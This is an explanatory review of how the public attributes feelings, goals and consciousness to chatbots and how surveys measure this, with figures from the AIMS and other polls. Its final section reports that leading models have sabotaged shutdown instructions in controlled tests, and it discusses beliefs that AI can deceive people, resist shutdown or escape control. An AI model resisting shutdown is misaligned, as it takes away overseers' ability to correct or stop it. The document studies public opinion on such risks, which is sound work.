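# How the public attributes desires and feelings to chatbots, and how this shapes judgments of AI risk

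## What does it mean to attribute a mind to a chatbot, and how is it measured?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, such as intentions or emotions, to something that is not human. People have always done this with animals, weather and machines. They do it more readily with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude than with most objects, because chatbots talk, and until recently only people could hold a fluent conversation. These chatbots are built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Psychologists use the term mind attribution for a person's judgment that an entity has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Researchers can therefore study the judgment without first settling whether any AI system has a mind. The judgment matters in practice because what people believe about a chatbot's inner life,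 including a firm belief that it has none, may affect how dangerous they think AI is, how far they trust it and what laws they want.

### Four meanings of one remark

Someone who says a flattering chatbot "wants to please me" is attributing a desire to it, but may mean this only as a figure of speech. Drivers similarly say that an old car has a mind of its own. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can think of a car this way while understanding that real mental states might require a brain.

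Saying that a chatbot "wants" something may also be a practical way to predict what it will do. Daniel Dennett called this strategy the "intentional stance": treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), includes his example of a chess program. A human opponent cannot follow the program's calculations, but can often guess its next move by assuming that it "wants" to protect its queen. Similarly, a user who assumes that a chatbot wants to please can predict that it will praise a weak essay, and can ask for harsh criticism to compensate. The prediction works equally well whether or not the chatbot really wants to please. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett treats what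 counts as an intentional system as a pragmatic question, separate from whether the system really has beliefs. Elsewhere he went further and held that any system the strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense. On that view, a useful fiction differs little from a true description, and survey respondents can hardly be expected to distinguish them.

People can use the same words out of social habit, so someone who types "thank you" to a chatbot may believe nothing in particular about it. In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his collaborators argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people treat computers by the same social rules as people. People usually judge someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking, and the group's best-known experiment tested whether they are as polite to computers. Stanford students took a lesson from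 a computer, which then tested them and displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on that same machine and others on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave an average of 5.6 and the second 4.5, according to Heyselaar (2023), *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that users in such experiments behaved socially even while denying that computers warranted it. Nass and his co-author Youngme Moon therefore distinguished this mindless response from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a deliberate belief. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) keeps the distinction.

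The evidence for this habit is weaker than its fame suggests. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants and found no effect, with both groups averaging 5.7. She suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. It is also possible, she notes, that participants assumed the two machines shared data through the cloud and were polite on both. Either way, a desktop computer that displays no face and never calls itself "I" is a poor stand-in for a chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots because they are still new and give richer social cues. This is a reasonable guess, but the failed replication neither confirms nor refutes it.

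Finally, the speaker may mean the remark literally and think the chatbot wants something. This belief matters most for judgments of risk, because a person who holds it can infer that the chatbot might resist if someone keeps it from getting what it wants. It is also hard to isolate. In Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley describes research in which thinking about objects activated the brain regions that people use to infer one another's mental states. He takes this as a hint that talk of an object's "mind of its own" may be more than metaphor. He may be right, but someone who merely found the intentional stance useful would probably show the same activity.

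### Agency and experience

People who attribute a mind to a chatbot also attribute particular mental capacities to it. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested whether people rank minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. In each of 2,399 online surveys, a respondent compared 13 characters, two at a time, on one mental capacity or one personal judgment. The characters included a baby, an adult woman, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters.

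The capacities fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and emotion, while agency covers planning, self-control and acting on goals. God scored high on agency and low on experience, which a single scale from less mind to more mind could not show. The table gives the loadings of six capacities, meaning how closely each one tracks each dimension, with 1 being a perfect match.

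| Capacity, as Gray and colleagues worded it | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Fear: feeling afraid or fearful | .93 | .31 |
| Pain: experiencing physical or emotional pain | .89 | .41 |
| Desire: longing or hoping for things | .76 | .64 |
| Joy: experiencing joy | .67 | .60 |
| Planning: making plans and working toward a goal | .55 | .82 |
| Self-control: restraining desires, emotions or impulses | .18 | .97 |

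Emotions fall under experience, though joy only barely does. Desire falls under both experience and agency, even when it is worded as "longing or hoping," which leans toward feeling. For example, "It wants to please me" can mean that the chatbot yearns for approval or that it steers its answers toward whatever wins approval.

The ambiguity is greater for a survival drive, a supposed tendency of an AI system to keep itself running. Gray and colleagues did not ask about this, but under their dimensions it could take two forms. A chatbot that dreads being switched off would have experience, while one that avoids being switched off because it could not otherwise finish its task would need only agency, without feelings. A survey question about whether AI "wants to survive" will not show which form respondents have in mind.

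The two dimensions also related differently to moral judgments. Gray and colleagues asked which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, and the answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). These differences are a reason to expect that perceived agency and perceived experience will affect fear of AI differently. However, the correlations compare the average ratings of 13 characters, and correlations between averages are typically much stronger than those between individual people's ratings.

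Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that the two-part scheme is premature. It may describe how people distinguish between kinds of beings, such as a frog and a god, but still misdescribe how they divide up mental life itself. Their studies produced three groups of capacities, which they named body, heart and mind. This division puts hunger and joy in different groups, whereas Gray and colleagues class both as "experience". The distinction has some relevance to chatbots, since a person could easily credit one with something like pride but never with hunger. Still, agency and experience remain the field's common terms, and they are good enough for most of the evidence on AI.

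### Why some people see a mind and others do not

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the standard explanation, which proposes that three things determine when people anthropomorphize. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the case. People know human life best, and a voice or a pair of eyes is enough to bring that knowledge to mind. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" presumably does the same. The second is the motivation to explain and predict an agent's behaviour, so people should talk more about a chatbot's moods and intentions when it suddenly refuses a harmless request than when it works as usual. The third is the desire for company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier findings that lonely people anthropomorphize AI more.

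Only the first of these depends much on the chatbot. Two people can use the same chatbot on the same day and form different beliefs about it because one is lonelier or more puzzled than the other. For this reason, Freire and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphic design, the human-like cues a company builds in, from anthropomorphism, the user's interpretation of those cues.

### The measuring instruments

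Researchers mostly use three kinds of question to measure mind attribution. The AIMS survey (AI, Morality, and Sentience) asked representative samples of US adults all three kinds, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from 2021 and 2023.

The most detailed instrument is a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") for a single capacity, such as how far current AI systems are capable of "experiencing emotions". Sliders can separate agency from experience, and they register small shifts. In 2023 Anthis and colleagues added sliders specifically for large language models, including "having their own motivations" and "deciding their own goals". The second is close to autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself and choose one's own goals. Slider averages are hard to interpret. The mean for emotions in 2023 was 36.8,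 which could result if nearly everyone sees a little emotion in AI, or if just over a third of people are certain of it and everyone else rejects it. Individual answers can also be ambiguous, since a respondent who chooses 50 may see a moderate amount of emotion or may be unsure.

A second instrument measures people's general tendency to anthropomorphize. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) introduced the questionnaire to capture stable differences between people, and found that scores predict how much moral concern, responsibility and trust people extend to an agent. Respondents answer 15 items on a scale from 0 to 10. The items, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), include "To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?" and others about cows, the ocean and the wind. The full scale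 can therefore show that a person tends to attribute minds to many kinds of things, which helps researchers tell whether a belief about chatbots is specific to chatbots. It does not measure what that person thinks of ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2010. Anthis and colleagues used four items in this style, about computers, robots, digital simulations and AI.

The crudest measure is a question with the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure". Anthis and colleagues asked whether any "robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient. On the same page, they defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, because respondents might otherwise take the word to mean "clever". This format gives the share of the population that chooses each answer and, unlike a slider, separates people who are unsure from people who say no. But it doesn't measure degrees,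 and because the question asks about "any" robot or AI, someone could answer "yes" while thinking of a secret laboratory robot, even if they would never say the same of a chatbot. Anthis and colleagues later asked about ChatGPT separately.

The finding can depend on which of these instruments is used. Between 2021 and 2023, the averages on all four AIMS sliders for AI in general rose by about two to four points, but answers to the 0-to-10 items and the sentience question did not change significantly. Only one of the three instruments therefore supports the claim that Americans increasingly see minds in AI. All three record only what people are willing to state, so they miss social habits that people deny having, which only behaviour can reveal. They also cannot distinguish people who literally believe that an AI has goals from those who find "it has goals" a convenient description.

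### Denial as a position of its own

An anti-anthropomorphic attitude is the conviction that AI has no wants, feelings or understanding and should not be described as if it did. Some cognitive scientists hold this attitude. In a paper that Freire and colleagues discuss, Goddu and colleagues argue that language models "don't know anything" in the human sense, and that crediting them with even part of human knowledge is "misguided and downright dangerous".

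A slider score of zero for emotions is not enough to identify this attitude, which combines a belief that AI lacks mental capacities with a rule against speaking as if it had them. The score may come from someone who firmly denies that chatbots have emotions or from someone who has never thought about it. It may also come from a programmer who is sure that chatbots feel nothing but still says all day that the model "wants" a shorter prompt. Freire and colleagues, by contrast, urge restraint in describing AI while leaving open whether artificial consciousness is possible. A person can also rate feelings at zero and planning at 90. To measure the attitude properly, a survey would have to ask how certain people are that AI lacks each capacity, and separately whether they object when others speak as if it had them. None of the three instruments above does this.

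### From correlation to cause

Suppose a survey finds that people who attribute feelings to chatbots also rate AI as more dangerous. This correlation could arise in several ways. Attributing feelings to chatbots may make people fear AI, fear of AI may make people look for a mind behind the threat, or a taste for science fiction may lead to both. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the causes they measured.

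In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions and then ask everyone the same questions. For example, half the participants might read about a chatbot that "wants to keep running" and the other half about one that "is set to keep running". Random assignment spreads traits such as an interest in science fiction roughly evenly across the two groups, so a reliable difference in the answers can be attributed to the wording.

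Cohen's d expresses the size of such a difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the first group rates the danger at 55 out of 100 on average, the second group at 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then

d = (55 − 50) / 20 = 0.25.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a d of 0.25, the two groups overlap heavily. A randomly chosen person who read "wants" will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

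Smaller effects take larger samples to detect. Heyselaar calculated that she needed 128 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.5; a d of 0.25 would take roughly 500. The original politeness experiment compared two groups of about ten students, and its published statistics imply a d of around 1.6. That is enormous for social psychology and should have raised suspicion sooner, given the small sample. Heyselaar's replication found a d of −0.03.

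Researchers can randomize how a chatbot is described, but not what readers come to believe about it. Readers told that a chatbot "wants to keep running" may conclude that it has desires, but they may also conclude that it is more capable, and that alone could frighten them. Careful researchers therefore check which beliefs the wording changed. A similar problem arises when researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot and then measure how much each of them anthropomorphizes it, as in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Because participants are not randomly assigned to see a mind in the chatbot, any link between that perception and a later outcome is still a correlation.

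## How many people think chatbots have feelings or consciousness?

About one US adult in five says that a sentient AI already exists. About two in three think it at least somewhat possible that ChatGPT has conscious experience. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions and offered different answer choices. Much of the disagreement over how many people believe chatbots are conscious is about how to count those who are unsure.

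### The AIMS survey

The lower figure comes from AIMS. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an early version of the paper by Anthis and colleagues, describes AIMS as a preregistered, longitudinal survey, meaning that the researchers registered their plans before collecting data and repeat their questions over the years. One wave in 2021 and two in 2023 reached 3,500 people in total. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) explains that Ipsos and other large survey panels supplied respondents to match the census on age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. Many other studies of AI minds recruit from Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and its samples match the population less closely.

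In 2023, respondents rated AI higher on thinking than on feeling, with higher average slider scores for "thinking analytically" and "being rational" than for "experiencing emotions" or "having feelings". These averages had risen slightly since 2021, but few other answers had changed. Sentience Institute, the research organisation that runs AIMS, found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons between the two years.

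The averages were lower when Anthis and colleagues asked specifically about large language models. This is odd if fluent conversation makes people see a mind in AI, because language models are the AI systems that converse. People probably took "AI" to include something more impressive than ChatGPT, such as a robot from a film. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it, and 8% named robots or science fiction. Ratings of "AI" are therefore an imprecise measure of what people believe about chatbots.

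When Anthis and colleagues asked directly whether any existing robot or AI is sentient, about 18% said yes in 2021. The table gives the later answers and those from a second sample, which Pauketat and colleagues recruited from Prolific in 2024 to see how much the source of respondents affects the results.

| Does any existing robot or AI have sentience? | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, national sample | 18.8% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
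| 2024, national sample | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| 2024, Prolific sample | 11% | 64% | 25% |

The share of believers in the national samples hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. It fell from 18.8% to 17%, but the 2024 figure has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the fall may be chance. Chatbots became common during those years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and half of Americans were using large language models by January 2025, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025). If talking to a chatbot commonly convinced people that it was sentient, the share should have grown. But it could also have stayed steady because some people came to believe this while others stopped believing it after watching a chatbot make silly mistakes.

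Sentience Institute ran another survey wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but the trend figures that Pauketat and colleagues published in February 2026 end with 2024.

### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed a stratified sample of 300 people in the United States, in which chosen groups appeared in set proportions. Respondents rated ChatGPT from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious experiences". About a third chose 1. Colombatto and Fleming counted everyone else as granting ChatGPT some possibility of consciousness, whether they rated it 5 or 95. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, which the two wrote with Jonathan Birch, reuses the same scale.

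The publicity overstated the findings. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto said that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science ran the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Both statements count people who think there is a small chance that ChatGPT has experiences as believing that it does.

It is also uncertain what respondents thought they were rating. The study was about phenomenal consciousness, which philosophers describe as there being something it is like to be a conscious creature. According to Live Science, the researchers themselves think that non-experts do not understand the concept as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. Still, people who rated ChatGPT higher for consciousness also tended to credit it with more of the mental states that go with experience, so the ratings were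 not random.

### Why the same public can produce both figures

Colombatto and Fleming may have found more believers than AIMS partly because the AIMS definition of sentience requires something like happiness or suffering. Their respondents could rate ChatGPT above 1 if they thought it had only a bare awareness that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Asking about ChatGPT rather than AI in general cannot explain the gap. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is conscious should also think that some existing AI is, so the AIMS question should, if anything, get more yeses.

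The answer options probably account for more of the difference. In AIMS, people with doubts could say "not sure", and 39% of respondents did so in 2023. On a scale from 1 to 100, a doubtful person has little reason to pick 1, which means "clearly does not". If everyone who answered "yes" or "not sure" in AIMS (57.8% of the sample) had rated ChatGPT above 1, only about one in five of those who answered "no" would also have to do so to reach two-thirds. This rough calculation ignores every other difference between the surveys, but it shows that the figures could differ this much without any change of opinion.

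Probability estimates fit this account well. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked some respondents how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, which they defined as perceiving or feeling things from one's own point of view. The median answer was 5%. Someone who gives that estimate would fall within Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds, but would be unlikely to answer "yes" in the AIMS survey.

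The mean answer was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave large probabilities. This is close to the 17% to 19% of AIMS respondents who say yes, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a mean probability of 16% could arise even if nobody thought sentient AI more likely than not.

Sampling also affects the results, but it cannot produce a gap of nearly fifty points. A survey of 300 people has a margin of error of about five points for a share of this size. The share of believers was six percentage points lower in the 2024 Prolific sample than in the national one. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the AIMS items, even though Pauketat and colleagues had selected Prolific's "Representative Sample" option.

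### How the public compares with AI researchers

Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues the same questions. The table shows each group's estimates of the probability that AI systems would have subjective experience by a given date, and of the probability that they never would.

| AI systems with subjective experience | Researchers, median | Researchers, mean | Public, median | Public, mean |
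|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exist in 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| Exist by 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Exist by 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 29% | 25% | 37% |

The researchers gave lower probabilities than the public for 2024, but they were also less inclined to rule out subjective experience permanently, and this second difference was statistically significant. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference in the groups' typical timelines when they combined all the forecasts, including those from respondents who had named years instead of probabilities. Both groups gave a median of 2050 when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%.

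Many AI researchers firmly deny that present systems have experiences, but the belief that no machine could ever have them seems to be more common outside the field. This comparison could be biased if researchers who answer a survey about AI experience take the idea more seriously than colleagues who don't respond.

The groups also differed over what an AI could do without having experiences. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Dreksler and colleagues found no task on their list for which most researchers thought this. Someone who believes that only a being with feelings can do a therapist's job could infer that a chatbot that does it well must have feelings. People already use chatbots somewhat as they would a therapist. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026),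 half of the AI companion users surveyed said that they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI. Some may conclude that the chatbot feels something, and others that the job never required feelings. The survey does not show which inference is more common.

### What "not sure" may mean

Whether the public looks credulous or sceptical depends largely on how a writer counts people who are unsure. Among AIMS respondents who gave a definite answer in 2023, 31% were believers. Adding the unsure to the believers, as people who do not rule out sentient AI, raises the share to 58% of all respondents. Grouping the unsure with those who said no gives 81% who did not say yes.

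Many of those who answered "not sure" may know little about AI. In the 2024 national sample, 48% reported none of the experiences with robots or AI that Pauketat and colleagues listed, and only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with one. (The second figure seems low, given that half of Americans were using language models a few weeks later. Perhaps many people do not count typed requests as conversation.) In the Prolific sample, only 16% lacked any such experience and 64% had conversed with an AI. "Not sure" was 13 points less common there than in the national sample, and "no" was 19 points more common. We would expect this if people say "not sure" while AI is unfamiliar to them and mostly settle on "no" once it is familiar. But the Prolific respondents were also more educated, more liberal and less religious, and any of these traits might have contributed.

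Other respondents may have decided that nobody knows. Pauketat and colleagues also asked whether sentient AI is possible at all, and familiarity made much less difference here, with 40% of the national sample and 34% of the Prolific sample unsure. Experts do not seem to be more certain than the public. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 52 out of 100 on average, and the public rated theirs at 53. "Not sure" is also a reasonable reply to a question about *any* existing AI, since few people know what companies have built and not released.

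Finally, some respondents may lean towards yes but be embarrassed to say so, or lean towards no but not want to sound dogmatic. A follow-up question about which way they lean would help separate them from the truly undecided.

A single person's view can be just as hard to classify, as the dispute over Richard Dawkins showed in May 2026. In *When Dawkins met Claude* (2026), published on the website UnHerd, the evolutionary biologist describes his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot and asks what is left for consciousness to explain if a machine can make jokes and write poetry. He found Claude's response to his unpublished novel so perceptive that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Yet Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss point out in ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) that Dawkins did not express certainty. He also wrote that when he suspects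 Claude is not conscious, he keeps this to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. On a slider he might choose 80, but if offered only "yes", "no" and "not sure", he could honestly pick either "yes" or "not sure".

Dawkins's critics were more definite. Varoufakis (2026), in *AI and the false consciousness trap*, calls his remark "a bridge too far", though he admits to half believing that his own printer wants to thwart him. Olson (2026), in *AI’s Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings*, writes that Dawkins seemed to abandon his usual rigour. Koplin and Moss argue that a raw language model continues whatever text it receives, and that few people who used one would think it conscious. It gives that impression when developers train it to play a helpful assistant, though they could as easily have trained it to play a squirrel. This is a good explanation of why Claude seems conscious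 to Dawkins, but it would apply equally well whether or not Claude is conscious.

### Use and other differences between people

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review that compares judgments about animals with judgments about AI, cites this result alongside evidence that some kinds of language strengthen the impression that a chatbot has experiences, including emotional tone, autobiographical remarks and admissions such as "I might be wrong". Frequent users would encounter more of this language. In the Waterloo press release, Colombatto takes the result to show that conversation alone can lead people to see a mind in a chatbot.

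The correlation does not establish that use causes belief. People who already find ChatGPT companionable may use it more, and enthusiasm for technology could increase both use and belief. The AIMS results are also evidence against a strong effect of use, because the share of believers stayed level while the number of users grew.

In 2024, the national sample gave AI an average of 45.6 out of 100 on the mind-perception sliders. The Prolific sample gave it 40.6, even though its respondents had far more experience of AI. Pauketat and colleagues used a statistical decomposition to estimate how much of this five-point gap came from measured differences between the samples. One such difference was exposure, or how often people read or watch material about AI, from news to films. People with more exposure saw more mind in AI, so exposure should have given the Prolific sample the higher average.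 If the samples had matched on all the measured traits, the gap would have been about seven points. Something the researchers did not measure must therefore make Prolific users more sceptical, perhaps a habit of taking surveys or technical knowledge that the exposure question does not capture.

Age, income and politics each accounted for less than one point of the gap. The direction of the estimates implies that older, richer and more liberal respondents saw slightly less mind in AI. These figures provide little evidence of how strongly age divides the public, because the samples had similar age profiles, so age could hardly have explained a difference between them.

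Researchers who study AI consciousness are receiving more emails from people whose own conversations have convinced them that their AI is conscious, according to *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*. Surveys may be too blunt to detect this change. The number of emails could rise even if the share of believers in the population stayed level. If the number of users doubles and the same small fraction of them become convinced, the number of emails should double too. People who write to a researcher are also presumably much surer than the typical person who answers "yes" in a survey.

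### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Newer polls have produced higher figures, but they used different questions. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in many countries about AI, found that roughly one in three chatbot users has thought their chatbot might be conscious, according to ScienceAlert. This figure includes people who had the thought and then dismissed it, and it excludes people who do not use chatbots. It is therefore not evidence that belief has risen from the fifth that AIMS found, or that belief is more common elsewhere than among Americans.

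Some of the experiences behind such answers are modest. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, lists what participants said had made them feel that an AI understood them. Forty-five participants agreed with the answer that the AI had given the feedback they expected, and another 39 agreed with a participant who mentioned the chatbot's own statement that it understands human feelings. Nearly one in five people in the survey considered a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, but a person can hold that view without believing that the AI loves anyone back.

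In April 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults how likely it was that some AI systems would eventually develop consciousness. No more than 28% chose any one of the six answers. Opinion about the future looks as divided as opinion about the present.

In January 2025, 24% of language model users told Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center that the model they used most seemed to express hope, and 11% said it seemed to express sadness. These answers describe the model's behaviour, and a user can notice a sad tone without believing that the model feels sad. In the center's May 2026 survey of AI companion users, 39% thought AI "understands me better than most people" and 31% considered their chatbot a friend. These responses show attachment more clearly than they show belief that chatbots have feelings. A person can call a chatbot a friend because it is patient and always available,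 and still say that no AI can suffer.

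## Do people think chatbots have goals of their own or want to survive?

Americans are more willing to say that a chatbot has goals than that it has feelings. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rate large language models on average a little below the midpoint for motivations and about ten points lower for emotions. It is much less clear whether they think a chatbot wants to survive, because pollsters have mostly asked about control of AI instead.

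### Ratings of goals and motivations

For the 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues wrote ten slider questions about the agency of current language models. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports averages ranging from 51.4 for being friendly with humans to 41.1 for self-awareness. The table compares five of these averages with the two ratings for feeling.

| Capacity of current language models | Average rating (0 to 100) |
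|---|---|
| Being friendly with humans | 51.4 |
| Seeking power | 44.1 |
| Having their own motivations | 42.8 |
| Deciding their own goals | 41.6 |
| Self-awareness | 41.1 |
| Experiencing emotions | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 31.9 |

Friendliness may have the highest average rating because the word can describe how ChatGPT behaves as well as what motivates it. ChatGPT behaves in a friendly way to almost everyone, so the average would surely be higher than 51.4 if all the respondents had rated its behavior. Some of them were probably judging whether its friendliness is sincere.

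The rating of 44.1 for seeking power is harder to explain, because nothing in an ordinary exchange, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, looks like a bid for power. Respondents may have drawn on films and news stories, or on their opinion of the companies that build chatbots. The ratings date from 2023, before many people had used a chatbot that could carry out long tasks by itself.

An average of 44 does not show that the typical American thinks language models seek power to a moderate degree. Anthis and colleagues report averages and standard errors, which indicate how much an average would vary from one sample to the next. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of respondents gives the standard deviation of the individual answers. For a standard error of 0.939 and 1,099 respondents, that is

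0.939 × √1,099 ≈ 31.

The standard deviation was near 31, and although the survey's weighting may make the true figure slightly lower, the answers clearly varied a great deal. The standard deviation would be zero if everyone had chosen 44, and about 50 if 44% had chosen 100 and everyone else 0. The public therefore neither agreed on a middling answer nor split into two camps, each certain it was right.

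Very different patterns of opinion could still produce nearly the same average and standard deviation. If 60% of respondents choose 50 because they have no idea, 14% choose 100 and 26% choose 0, the average is 44 and the standard deviation is 31. If instead 12% choose 0 and the rest hold views spread evenly across the whole scale, the average is again 44 and the standard deviation is about 32.

Sentience Institute offers the data from its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* for download, and counting the people who chose exactly 50 would help to tell these cases apart. A large cluster at 50 would not be surprising, since 39% of respondents in 2023 were "not sure" whether any existing AI is sentient.

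### Agents that can hardly be wronged

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans, recruited through Prolific, to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a cat, a corporation and an adult human. This provided comparisons that are missing when people rate a language model by itself. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description.

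Participants rated each entity's agency, through questions about planning and self-control, and its experience, through questions about pain and pleasure. They also rated its moral agency (how far it can be held responsible for causing harm) and its moral patiency (how far others can wrong it).

ChatGPT's average agency rating fell around the middle of the AI systems' ratings, which ranged from 21.9 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.4 for Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Participants rated all of the AI systems below an ant on agency. Their ratings of ChatGPT's experience did not differ significantly from their ratings for a rock. They gave ChatGPT about as much moral agency as a cat but far less moral patiency than an ant. People therefore see systems such as ChatGPT more as agents than as beings that can be wronged, but not as very capable agents.

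Among the AI systems, perceived agency and experience together explained only 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings. Cicero had the highest agency rating of any AI system but one of the lowest for moral agency. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car had the highest moral agency rating, 54.6, which did not differ significantly from a chimpanzee's. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of the harm a system can cause, which for a car includes death, may affect these ratings.

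The descriptions participants read may have influenced the results. Cicero's included that it can "use deceptive strategies", while ChatGPT's mentioned only conversation and information. Seeing a chatbot at work can also change how people judge it. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts.

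No AI system in this study averaged more than 17 for experience, whereas AIMS respondents gave language models about 32 for emotions and feelings. Judging by Pauketat and colleagues' comparison, the scepticism of Prolific users can explain only about five points of this gap. Pain and pleasure may also seem less plausible in a chatbot than "emotions" do. Comparing chatbots with other entities may matter most, because a participant who has rated a cat's capacity for pain has a reason to put a chatbot near zero, while someone without that reference point may express "probably not much" as 30.

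The agency ratings don't show whether people think chatbots have goals of their own, because an entity can plan and work towards goals that someone else chose, as a satnav does when it plans a route to the driver's destination. The AIMS wording, "deciding their own goals", comes closer to autonomy, but a high rating on that item doesn't show that the respondent thinks survival is one of those goals.

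### Wanting to survive, resisting shutdown and being impossible to stop

People who worry about switching off an AI may believe that it wants to survive, that it would act to keep running, or that nobody could switch it off. They can hold any of these beliefs without the others. A chatbot might want to survive but have no way to prevent a shutdown. It might also block a shutdown only to finish a task, without wanting to survive. And people might be unable to switch off a system that has no desires and doesn't resist, because hospitals and banks depend on it or because copies of it run in too many places.

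Direct survey evidence on whether people think AI wants to survive is hard to find. The AIMS item on "having their own motivations" comes close, but a respondent who gives a high rating may be thinking of a motive to please users or sell them something.

There is more evidence on whether people think AI would act to keep itself running. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. Respondents said whether AI already had each of several abilities, would gain it within some number of years, or would never have it. Fewer than half said that AI can already act to prevent its own shutdown.

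The pollsters scored "already can" as the correct answer, which is defensible. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) notes that leading models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests. But a respondent could believe AI can block a shutdown and still doubt that it would do so unless someone told it to. The figure also leaves out people who expect AI to gain this ability within a few years.

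The same scoring makes a finding about knowledge and worry harder to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarises the survey, says that people who know more about AI "demand tighter safeguards". Of those with high knowledge scores, 77% called "AI systems becoming impossible to control" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those with low scores. The finding is partly circular, because respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, and anyone who believes those things has grounds for worry.

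Survey questions about control come closest to measuring the belief that people could not switch AI off. In AIMS, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, so a large minority did not. But control also includes making a system behave well while it is running, which a company might be unable to do even if it could shut the system down at any moment.

Across the whole Bryson Gillette sample, 66% considered loss of control a good reason not to build superhuman AI. This figure doesn't measure how likely they thought loss of control was, because people can consider even a small chance of disaster a good reason for caution.

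In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely US voters told the AI Policy Institute that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Although this is the most striking figure, it is the weakest evidence of what people expect, because people can want a safeguard without expecting to need it. The question also did not define an off switch. It could mean withdrawing access to a model or cutting the power to a data centre, and a voter might think one of these easy and the other hopeless.

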